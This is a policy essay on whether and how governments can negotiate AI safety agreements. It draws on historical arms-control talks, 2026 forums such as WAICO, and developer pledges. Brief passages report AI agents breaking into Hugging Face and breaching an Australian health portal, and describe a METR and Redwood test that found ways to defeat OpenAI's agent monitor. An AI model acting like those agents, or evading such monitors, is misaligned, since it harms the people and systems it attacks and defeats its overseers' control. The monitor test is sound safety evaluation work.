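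Eric Min, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, has studied how often governments talk for such reasons in wartime. For *Words of War* (2025), he used several hundred historical sources to record, day by day, when the parties to 92 wars between states fought and when they negotiated. The wars took place between 1823 and 2003. He counted talks only if official representatives exchanged explicit proposals, directly or through a mediator, with at least the ostensible aim of agreeing. Of the 189 periods of negotiation he found, 49 directly ended the fighting, or about a quarter. (One of his later chapters counts 52.)

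Min calls talks insincere if at least one party uses them for something other than reaching an agreement, and describes two main motives. One is to shift blame. In 1948 Israel's delegation helped draft a UN Security Council resolution calling for a negotiated peace because it expected the Arab states to reject it and draw the criticism. The other is to gain time. When Polish and Soviet diplomats met in Minsk in 1920, both sides wanted to see how a battle near Warsaw would turn out, so each made its preconditions harsher, expecting the other to refuse. A party can therefore use a precondition to stall even after talks have opened.

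Min argues that insincere talks became easier after 1945, when the United Nations and other outsiders began to press for negotiations in almost every war. A government that negotiates because outsiders insist looks less weak than one that asks for talks itself. To check that 1945 was a turning point, he used statistical tests to find the year in which the frequency of talks changed most, and the result matched the end of the Second World War.

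| | Wars up to 1945 | Wars after 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Days of war with talks | 11% | 28% |
| Periods of talks that the parties started themselves | 89 | 24 |
| Periods of talks that came from outside pressure | 27 | 49 |
| When fighting became one step more one-sided, change in the chance that talks began | +15% | No clear change |
| The same, for the chance that talks led to a settlement | +27% | +122% |

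The last two rows come from a model that follows each war as it moves between fighting, talking and ending. Min measured how one-sided the fighting had been over the previous 60 days, because both parties can judge from a clear trend what to expect if they fight on. Before 1945, such a trend made parties more likely to talk and to settle. After 1945, they talked regardless of what was happening on the battlefield, but still settled mainly when there was a trend. The 122 per cent figure is rough, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 316 per cent.

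When the parties had started talks themselves, the odds that the war would soon end were 11.8 times as high as on a day without talks. When outsiders had pressed them to talk, the odds were still 2.8 times as high. The gap gives some support to waiting until parties are ready. But parties that start their own talks usually want a settlement already, so much of the gap may reflect their readiness rather than any harm done by outsiders.

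Min also checked whether outsiders got poor results because they chose the hardest wars, using separate data on 151 attempts at diplomacy after 1945. Outsiders intervened far more often in wars between minor powers, and he found no sign that they waited for the most hopeless moments. Half of the attempts came in the first third of a war, before the parties had learned much from fighting, and 61 of these 75 early attempts failed to bring about talks or produced no concessions.

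### Do failed talks change what happens next?

A convener who starts talks early takes a risk, because failed talks can do more than waste time. Min compared the 60 days before and after each of 143 periods of talks that did not end a war. Afterwards, the fighting tended to shift in favour of the side that had been attacked, and battle results came closer to what one would have predicted from the two sides' resources before the war. He thinks the attacked side used the pause to mobilise. The change was largest after the first failed round. The effect disappeared when he ran the same comparison on random, invented periods of talks.

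The Falklands War of 1982 illustrates how this might work, but also how hard it is to prove. The American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, began mediating three days after Argentina invaded the islands. Neither side really wanted to compromise, and Britain moved its forces across the Atlantic while the diplomats talked. But the main British ships had sailed before Haig reached London, and they would have needed those weeks to reach the islands anyway. In other wars too, a party may agree to talk because it knows reinforcements are coming, so part of the change Min attributes to talks might have happened without the talks.

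In *Negotiation as a tool of war*, McInerny (2025) reports that Min thinks outsiders should encourage the parties to communicate and stand by to help, rather than continually insist on talks. That approach would suit AI diplomacy too, but Min's numbers do not apply to it, because there are no battles from which each side can learn how it would do without an agreement. Governments may also be more tempted to stall, because one that wants to avoid rules can let its companies keep working on AI while its diplomats exchange drafts.

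### Troop talks that ran for fifteen years

The most obvious case of governments stalling in arms control comes from the Cold War. In the early 1970s several members of NATO, the Western alliance, wanted to reduce their armies, and some American senators wanted to bring half of the US troops in Europe home. The US government opposed such cuts and proposed that NATO negotiate joint reductions with the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. These talks, which diplomats called Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions, opened in Vienna on 30 October 1973. Min writes that Washington and Moscow both encouraged the talks, intending them to languish, but he identifies them as the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, a separate forum that dealt mainly with borders, trade and human rights.

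Western governments wanted each alliance to reduce its ground troops in Central Europe to 700,000. The Warsaw Pact had more troops there and would have had to withdraw more, so it preferred cuts that preserved its lead. In 1976 it reported that it had about 805,000, while Western estimates put the number at about 960,000. To reach the ceiling, the Pact would have to withdraw 105,000 soldiers by its own count or 260,000 by the Western one. Both sides later accepted the ceiling, but they never agreed on how many soldiers were there to begin with. Unlike the ozone delegates, they never found a common way to calculate the effect of a proposal.

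The talks ended without a treaty on 2 February 1989. Five weeks later, new negotiations opened in the same city. After only 20 months, in November 1990, 22 states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals and allowed inspectors to verify compliance.

The Soviet position had changed in the meantime. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted to spend less on the military. His government accepted inspections on its own territory in 1986 and again in a missile treaty of 1987, and in December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 soldiers whether or not anyone else did. The fifteen years of talks in Vienna do not explain any of this. Other diplomats, negotiating elsewhere, made rapid progress on missiles, which also suggests that the decisive change took place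 in Moscow.

Through the old talks, diplomats from both alliances had come to know the subject and one another, and had learned how easily a dispute about the number of soldiers could block everything else. The new treaty counted tanks, artillery and aircraft, which are easier to see than soldiers and harder to dispute. That experience may have saved some months, but the early years of talks did not make the treaty possible.

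The talks worked well for governments that had wanted to avoid cuts. NATO members largely maintained their military spending during them, and anyone who proposed sending troops home faced the objection that the West should save its reductions for the bargain in Vienna. A government could use an AI dialogue in the same way, by telling its legislature that regulating its own companies would give away a concession its negotiators might trade. The longer the dialogue lasted, the longer this argument would delay rules that the country could adopt on its own.

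### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspectors. In 1992 Russia's president admitted that the Soviet Union had broken it with a large secret programme. Government experts then spent two years on a technical study of 21 possible measures for checking compliance. In January 1995 diplomats in Geneva began negotiating a protocol that would make some of these measures binding.

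By the spring of 2001 the Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, receive visits from an international staff and accept investigations if another state accused them of cheating. On 25 July the US representative, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He said it would not help catch violators and would put American biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk, and that no rewording could solve the problem.

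These talks shared many of the advantages of the ozone negotiations, including years of technical preparation, experienced delegates and a chairman who wanted a deal. But the experts could not settle what inspections would prove, because much of the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. Industry's incentives also differed from those in the ozone talks. DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, while the pharmaceutical companies had little to gain from inspection visits and risked exposing their secrets. Frontier AI developers may be closer to the pharmaceutical companies, unless a treaty also forces their rivals to accept burdens the developers already bear.

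The United States had shown signs of being unready long before 2001. President Clinton supported a protocol in public, but his government's agencies disagreed about inspections, and its negotiators worked to limit them. Several other governments, including China, Iran and Russia, also had objections, but the American rejection meant they did not have to press them to the end.

The failure made the next attempt harder. On the last day of a review conference that December, the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the other delegations were so angry that the conference adjourned for a year. Afterwards governments held annual meetings where they could discuss the convention but not negotiate. They did not create another group with verification on its agenda until December 2022.

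Some of that delay would have occurred anyway. In 2009 the Obama administration, which was generally friendlier to arms control, also declined to revive the protocol, so the American objections did not depend on one president or on the quarrel in Geneva. The talks probably did not cause the refusal, but they made it public and left supporters of inspections with a rejected text to defend. Quieter work by experts might have revealed the same disagreement with less damage. Because no later agreement was reached, the early years of talks could not have contributed to one.

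### Autonomous weapons: what did governments decide in November 2026?

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and the talks are still going on. These weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The convention already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but its members normally decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new one.

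Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). That October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, reported that 98 states supported a binding instrument halfway through the conference.

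The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November and gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, possibly a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that governments had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate one.

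The wording shows how far the main opponents would go. The conference used "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The same report, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, names the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules. By Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit that week, Washington was willing to agree with China on a principle for military AI but would not accept a legal obligation in Geneva.

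Twelve years of talks have given the experts the forum they needed to agree on elements of an instrument. That text would save time if the major military powers later wanted a treaty, as the 1985 arrangements did for ozone. But the published accounts of the conference contain no evidence that the talks have given the United States or Russia a reason to accept binding rules. Meanwhile, armies are using more autonomous systems. Governments that come to depend on them will have more to lose from a ban, much as India and Pakistan did while they added to their stocks of fissile material.

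Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the opponents are stalling or slowly becoming readier, because they would accept two more years of work in either case. The content of the drafts should be better evidence than the length of the process. If the United States and Russia propose limits that would require them to change weapons they already have or plan to build, they are probably negotiating in earnest. If they spend the two years on definitions that leave out those weapons, supporters of a treaty will have to decide whether to keep waiting or write one without the two countries.

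## Which governments have to be ready before the others begin?

Whoever convenes AI safety talks has to decide whether to wait for reluctant powers, as supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons do. The convener can invite every state, a small group of the states that matter most, or whichever states are willing.

Universal talks give everyone affected a say, but how well they work depends on the rules for making decisions. Negotiators on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, worked by consensus until March 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text. Its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020. Supporters of the fissile material treaty never moved their negotiations out of the Conference on Disarmament in this way.

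A small group would include the states with frontier AI developers, and perhaps the companies too. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also began with a small group. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to an 18-nation committee, whose other members pressed them for promises on peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament. Almost every state eventually joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three acquired nuclear weapons, though Israel has not confirmed having them.

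In a willing group, governments that already share an aim write the rules and let others join later. They can move fast because no participant wants to block an agreement, but the states they most want to restrain may stay away.

### What happens if everyone must be ready?

Suppose that each state has an 80 per cent chance of being ready, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are ready is 64 per cent for two states, 11 per cent for ten and 0.1 per cent for thirty. For thirty states to have an even chance of all being ready, each would need about a 98 per cent chance. If each state's chance stays at 80 per cent but the convener opens the talks once any twenty of the thirty are ready, the chance that the talks can begin is 97 per cent.

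Governments tend to be ready at the same times because they read the same news and worry about the same great powers. Suppose relations between Washington and Beijing are good 70 per cent of the time, when each state has a 98 per cent chance of being ready, and bad the rest of the time, when the chance is only 38 per cent. Each state is still ready 80 per cent of the time, but all of them are much more likely to be ready at once than if they decided independently.

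| Number of states | All ready, if independent | All ready, if relations between the powers affect everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 72% |
| 10 | 11% | 57% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 38% |

Assuming that governments become ready independently therefore exaggerates the difficulty. But the second column shows that a convener gains little by working on thirty governments separately when relations are bad. If each state has a 0.38 probability of being ready, the probability that even ten are all ready is less than one in ten thousand.

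Governments also wait for one another. In a group of ten states, one might be willing to join talks on its own, another once one state has joined, another once two have, and so on up to the last, which waits for the other nine. If the talks opened, all ten would join. But if the convener asked them beforehand whether they were ready to start, only one would say yes. If that state decided to wait for another to join first, none would join, even though the other nine had not changed their minds.

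Something like this may have happened with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the intergovernmental body China proposed in July 2025. According to *China Plants The Flag*, in the newsletter AI Central, for a year no country announced that it would join, and then 29 signed on the same day. *China Plants The Flag* infers that Beijing did much bilateral work behind the scenes. A convener who counted public commitments in June 2026 would have found almost none.

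One government's decision can also make another less likely to join. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States was drafting a letter telling 35 countries they could not belong to both camps. According to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI, in February 2026. It stayed out of WAICO in July. The two decisions may be connected, though India's quarrels with China are enough to explain its absence without American pressure.

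Some treaties require unanimity before they take effect rather than before negotiations begin. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 enters into force only when 44 named states have all ratified it. Thirty years later, nine ratifications were missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Meanwhile, the other members built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which has detected every North Korean nuclear test. But the treaty's on-site inspections can't begin until it is in force.

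### What did a willing group achieve on landmines?

In May 1996, members of the UN convention under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons ended a review of it with only modest restrictions on anti-personnel mines, because stronger ones could not win consensus. That October, Canada hosted a meeting in Ottawa for governments that wanted a ban. States had to endorse a declaration in favour of a ban to take part fully, but others could observe. Fifty governments endorsed it. At the end of the meeting, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised even his allies by inviting the governments back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated.

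The delegates who settled the text in Oslo in September 1997 could decide by a two-thirds vote. The United States attended and asked for an exception for Korea, a delay of several years, and permission to keep mines that protected its anti-tank weapons. When the others refused, it declined to sign. Under a consensus rule, it could have held out for the exceptions or blocked the treaty. Russia and China also stayed out. In December, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation, 122 states signed. The ban came into force in March 1999, once 40 of them had ratified it.

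The treaty's members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosives left by wars fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013. Some of that decline would have happened without a treaty, because wars ended and charities were already clearing mines. The ban may have influenced states that never joined, and the United States has hardly used such mines since 1991. But it stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the stigma created by the ban cannot fully explain US restraint.

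A partial ban was worth having because a country that clears its own fields protects its own farmers, whatever Russia does. It gave members less protection when their own security worsened. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, several of Ukraine's neighbours decided they might need mines to slow an attack. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine, which under the treaty could not complete a withdrawal during the war, announced that it was suspending its obligations, a step the treaty does not provide for. Casualties had climbed back above 6,000 in 2024.

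So five governments were ready for a ban without Russia only while they did not expect to fight Russia. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty. About 160 members remain, and none left for more than 25 years, a much longer period than most AI proposals cover. But an AI agreement would have to survive faster changes. A government that gives up a capability while a rival outside the agreement keeps improving it may want to leave much sooner than Finland did.

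### Which forums already exist?

By late 2026 several forums dealt with AI across borders, and they differed mainly in who could join and what the members could decide.

| Forum | Members | Who gets in | Power to negotiate | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, since 2023 | 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley; nearly 90 signatories at New Delhi | Whoever the host invites | Declarations only | Joint statements, voluntary promises by companies, an international scientific report |
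| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving as individuals | The secretary-general proposes, the General Assembly appoints | None | Its task is a yearly summary of the evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Open to all | None | A first meeting in Geneva in 2026; the next is due in New York in 2027 |
| Network of AI safety and security institutes | Ten founding members, including the US, the UK and the EU, but not China | The members choose | None; the work is technical | Joint tests of models |
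| WAICO | 38 signatories, including China and Russia | Any state | A Council takes decisions | A founding agreement |
| Council of Europe convention | European states, the EU and others, including the US, have signed | Open to the states that negotiated it; others need the members' consent | The text is already a treaty | Binding duties on human rights, with an exemption for national security |

The AI summits have attracted more signatories since 2023 but have focused less on safety. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the United States and China both signed a declaration that warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models. Safety was still the main subject at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. In Paris in February 2025, the host widened the subject to inclusion and sustainability, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. The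 United States did endorse the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which was about spreading the benefits of AI and contained only voluntary commitments. Switzerland is due to hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027. As host it can choose the guests and the subject, so it could return to safety, but with nearly 90 potential signatories, it will probably lose signatures if it asks for more.

The General Assembly created the UN panel and the Dialogue in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's forty members by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, though two of the members are American academics. The UN could begin without American consent because the panel only reviews evidence. If the same majority tried to negotiate limits on American companies, Washington could ignore the resulting text.

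The institutes' network has gone furthest into technical work. Its members have run the same tests on the same models in different languages to see why their results differed. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name in favour of measurement and evaluation, in keeping with American preferences. They could work together early because they already had similar aims and some access to models. But their results are unlikely to persuade Beijing, because only one side's allies have agreed on the tests.

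Among these forums, WAICO is the only new organisation with its own treaty. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives its purpose as international cooperation and global governance that will keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. Any state can join, and the Council may admit other states and organisations as observers, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a briefing from a European standards project in China. Joining takes little effort; eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) shows that six did so through their diplomats in China.

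WAICO's stated aims have changed since it was proposed. In 2025 a Chinese official said its first job would be to draft technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. That autumn Xi told Asia-Pacific leaders that it could set governance rules, Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) reported. By the signing, according to SESEC, its first priority was training and access to AI for developing countries, followed by matching AI suppliers with customers and supporting the UN. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years.

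These priorities made it easy for governments to join, but joining does not show that they are ready to negotiate on safety. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, but notes that most have little AI technology of their own. WAICO may matter more for standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a post-Soviet communications body, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions. If the members adopt Chinese methods for testing models, they will have settled part of a later safety agreement without US involvement.

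The organisation was still being set up in November. China became the first member to ratify the agreement, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on the 9th. The Russian government then adopted it by decree. According to the Russian site Klerk, the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but the decree took effect on the same day, so the date may apply only to Russia.

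The Council of Europe (2024) took a more selective approach with its convention on AI and human rights. The preamble refers to extending cooperation to other states that share the same values. Such a group can agree on more because its members' positions are closer from the start, but a preamble about shared values will not attract China.

### Why not wait for Washington?

Trump ruled out global rules again on 19 November. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He also said that AI had some bad elements and that people had to be very careful in managing them. He objected to an international authority over American AI, which did not rule out the exchanges he had agreed to with Xi. The position predates the Shenzhen meeting and has not changed despite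 a year of serious incidents, so anyone who makes American readiness a condition for universal talks should expect to wait at least until the next president.

The day before Trump spoke, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance on AI an "enormous risk" and said it was past time to develop international frameworks. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had said at the Shanghai conference in July that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology and that every nation needed a say in governing it, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

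Smaller states had recently learned how much they depended on American decisions. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to two of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which forced the company to restrict foreigners' access. The Indian Express' *In China's creation of new global AI body* cites this as a reason to fear that safety could become a pretext for denying technology to other countries. For a government with that fear, waiting until the leading powers are ready means letting them write the rules first.

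But these governments want different things. Carney wants to rein AI in, while many of WAICO's members mainly want more of it, on better terms. One agreement can serve both aims, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did when it promised access to civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. Until somebody proposes a similar bargain for AI, "the willing" are at least two groups with different aims.

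The European Union did not need Washington's agreement to regulate American AI companies, because those companies want European customers. Its AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a code of practice that explains how to comply, while Meta refused.

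The EU can bargain with access to a market of 450 million people, which few other governments can match. Even its reach is limited, because a developer can withhold a product from Europe, and EU law may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Trump has also threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies. A government that acts first therefore has to be ready for pressure from Washington as well as for the talks.

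One good argument for waiting for the United States and China is that if smaller states write a text first, the two powers may find it unacceptable in ways that an early conversation would have revealed. The landmine negotiators knowingly accepted that risk because they thought an exception for Korea would ruin the ban. On AI, a willing group might do better to begin with subjects on which it can succeed without either power.

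### Which subjects need both leading powers?

A group of governments can begin without the United States or China on subjects where its members would keep most of a rule's benefit even if that country did not adopt it. Where a country outside the group could undo the benefit, the group needs that country to take part.

Countries don't need anyone's permission to secure hospitals and power grids against AI-driven attacks, require laboratories to check who is ordering dangerous DNA, or share reports of the incidents they suffer. A warning system among only the affected countries would be slower than one that included the developer's government, because those countries may not know which model attacked them or whether others are at risk. But such a system would still have let Australia warn its neighbours about the OpenAI agent that breached its health portal.

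Shared testing can also start with a willing group, as the institutes' network did, if companies give its members access. China has less to lose from staying out of shared testing than from staying out of a treaty, and it can improve its own practice in the meantime. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release in the past year. Beijing could require all ten to do so without negotiating. Only the two powers themselves can provide the "mutual visibility" Thorbecke wants, which is enough knowledge of each other's fears and precautions to keep either from assuming the worst.

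Controls on releasing dangerous models especially need China's participation. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, a very large model whose weights it planned to publish. AI Central reported that the model's scores approached those of the best American models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards. If every Western government stopped its companies from releasing models that could help make a biological weapon, one release from China could still make such a model available to anyone, and a Western release could undermine Chinese controls in the same way.

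Limits on training depend more than other measures on both the United States and China taking part. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified, and China about 15 per cent. If every other country adopted a cap, it would cover only about a tenth of that computing power. If only one of the two adopted a cap, the other could catch up or pull ahead. Finland left the landmine treaty over the same problem, a rival that was not bound by the limits it had accepted.

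Even here, the two powers would need other governments. Inspectors checking a cap would want to know where the advanced chips go. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the chips used to train frontier models. The Netherlands could join any of these forums that admitted it, but Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, so talks open to all 193 UN members would leave out one of the governments best placed to count the chips.

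## What should AI developers and civil society groups show before they are admitted?

The Dutch and Taiwanese authorities could tell inspectors where the advanced chips had gone, but not what a developer was doing with them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Talks on limits therefore need the companies, whose staff know what the chips are being used for, and independent people who can check what the companies say. Whether a convener should require either group to qualify depends on what that group would do at the talks.

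### Party, adviser, observer or implementer?

A party helps make the decision. Governments rarely share this role, but they have done so since 1919 in the International Labour Organization (ILO), which writes treaties on working conditions. Each member country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, and all four vote independently.

An adviser supplies facts and comments on drafts but has no vote. Chemical manufacturers played this role before governments concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention. They met officials at a conference in Canberra in 1989, and some let negotiators try out inspections in their factories. An observer may watch and sometimes speak. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines was an observer in Oslo in 1997, where it could address the delegates, but only governments could vote.

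Those who will have to implement an agreement do not need to attend the negotiations. Chemical companies declare certain substances and admit international inspectors because their countries' laws require it, whether or not the companies wanted the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A company can advise during the talks and implement the result afterwards. An unready party to the talks can do more harm than a company in either role, because it can hold up the text or accept duties it will not carry out. Other experts can contradict an insincere adviser, and a government can fine an implementer that breaks the law.

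### Should developers have to pass a readiness check?

Supporters of an admission check can argue that much depends on the developers, who hold the technical facts and would have to carry out any limits. A company that attends only to learn its rivals' plans or weaken the text could ruin the talks. Governments have kept the tobacco industry at a distance for similar reasons, and the World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco treaty obliges them to protect health policy from the industry's commercial interests. But shutting out AI companies would leave negotiators knowing much less about what they were regulating, because outsiders can buy and test a cigarette but can't examine an unreleased AI model unless its developer lets them.

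A check also gives a reluctant company an easy way to stay away. If it must set up an incident-reporting office before joining, it can choose not to set one up. Checks favour companies that can afford them, too. If every company had to employ ten full-time safety specialists, they would make up 0.2 per cent of the staff at a company with 5,000 employees, but 20 per cent at a company with 50.

It seems better to invite every developer near the frontier as an adviser, and to ask only that each send someone who can answer for the company. The convener should still assess their readiness, because governments need to know which voluntary promises they can rely on. They can pass laws to cover the rest. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei arguing that regulation is the most effective way to slow development because it also covers companies that are "unwilling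 to cooperate voluntarily".

### What did the American developers want in 2026?

In late July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist were among the signatories. The signatories wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and were not yet asking for one.

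OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore better evidence of agreement between managers and many of their staff than of pressure from staff. Such agreement matters for a company's authority to make a deal, since a chief executive who promised restraint against his researchers' wishes might lose them to a rival.

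Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and asked companies to slow down now. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had behaved in ways that could be catastrophic in more capable models. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees.
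- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. It made no such promise about slowing down.

Altman agreed on the need for pacing and said OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Mark Zuckerberg's position was more limited. His 30 September post, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, praised American developers for committing to internal controls, audits and reviews but did not mention slowing down.

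OpenAI did make a sacrifice after the break-in. Without waiting for its competitors, it paused work on its next model and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. However, it also had to fix its own security. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts Amodei's motivation because he was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. The sale could also weaken his authority, because new shareholders might object if he gave up revenue for safety. Holland & Knight lists duties to shareholders among the legal risks of pacing.

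### Did the companies keep their promise about evaluators?

On 15 October, Anthropic announced an arrangement that gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, office space and company computers, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors.

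| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who and for how long | Six people from METR | Four organisations, including six people from Apollo for four months and a Transluce team for six weeks |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | What each project needs, which can include source code and unfinished models |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to treat them as colleagues | Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved |
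| Publishing | No prior approval, but Anthropic may remove certain confidential details | Public reports; Apollo may also describe the limits on its work |

The details come from CNA, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

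Anthropic appears to have kept its promise, though much of the evidence is Anthropic's own account. OpenAI has kept part of its promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standard for such work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

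Even narrow access can be useful. In October METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tried to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI deserves some credit for allowing the test, but the result suggests that in the autumn of 2026 the company could not yet guarantee that its agents would stay within limits it had agreed to. A convener should count this against OpenAI's capacity to keep such commitments, but not against its motivation.

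### What did the White House Accord add?

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the system. They also agreed to meet and develop common standards.

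Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord's signatories did not choose a common auditor or testing method. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, the one-page text contains no deadlines or penalties, and the companies had publicly demanded stricter rules in the weeks before. It also argues that every frontier developer already had the controls the Accord calls for. If so, a convener who used the Accord as an admission test would learn almost nothing about the signatories, while smaller developers would have to build a compliance department to get in.

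OpenAI cited the Accord when it announced its assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this worrying because the company did not mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September and may have been retreating to the Accord's weaker one. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects that those supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. Nobody can penalise a company for breaking the Accord, so a convener should give little weight to a signature on it.

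### What about the Chinese developers?

Chinese developers have made similar promises. Zhipu AI signed the voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In December of that year, 17 Chinese companies signed commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance.

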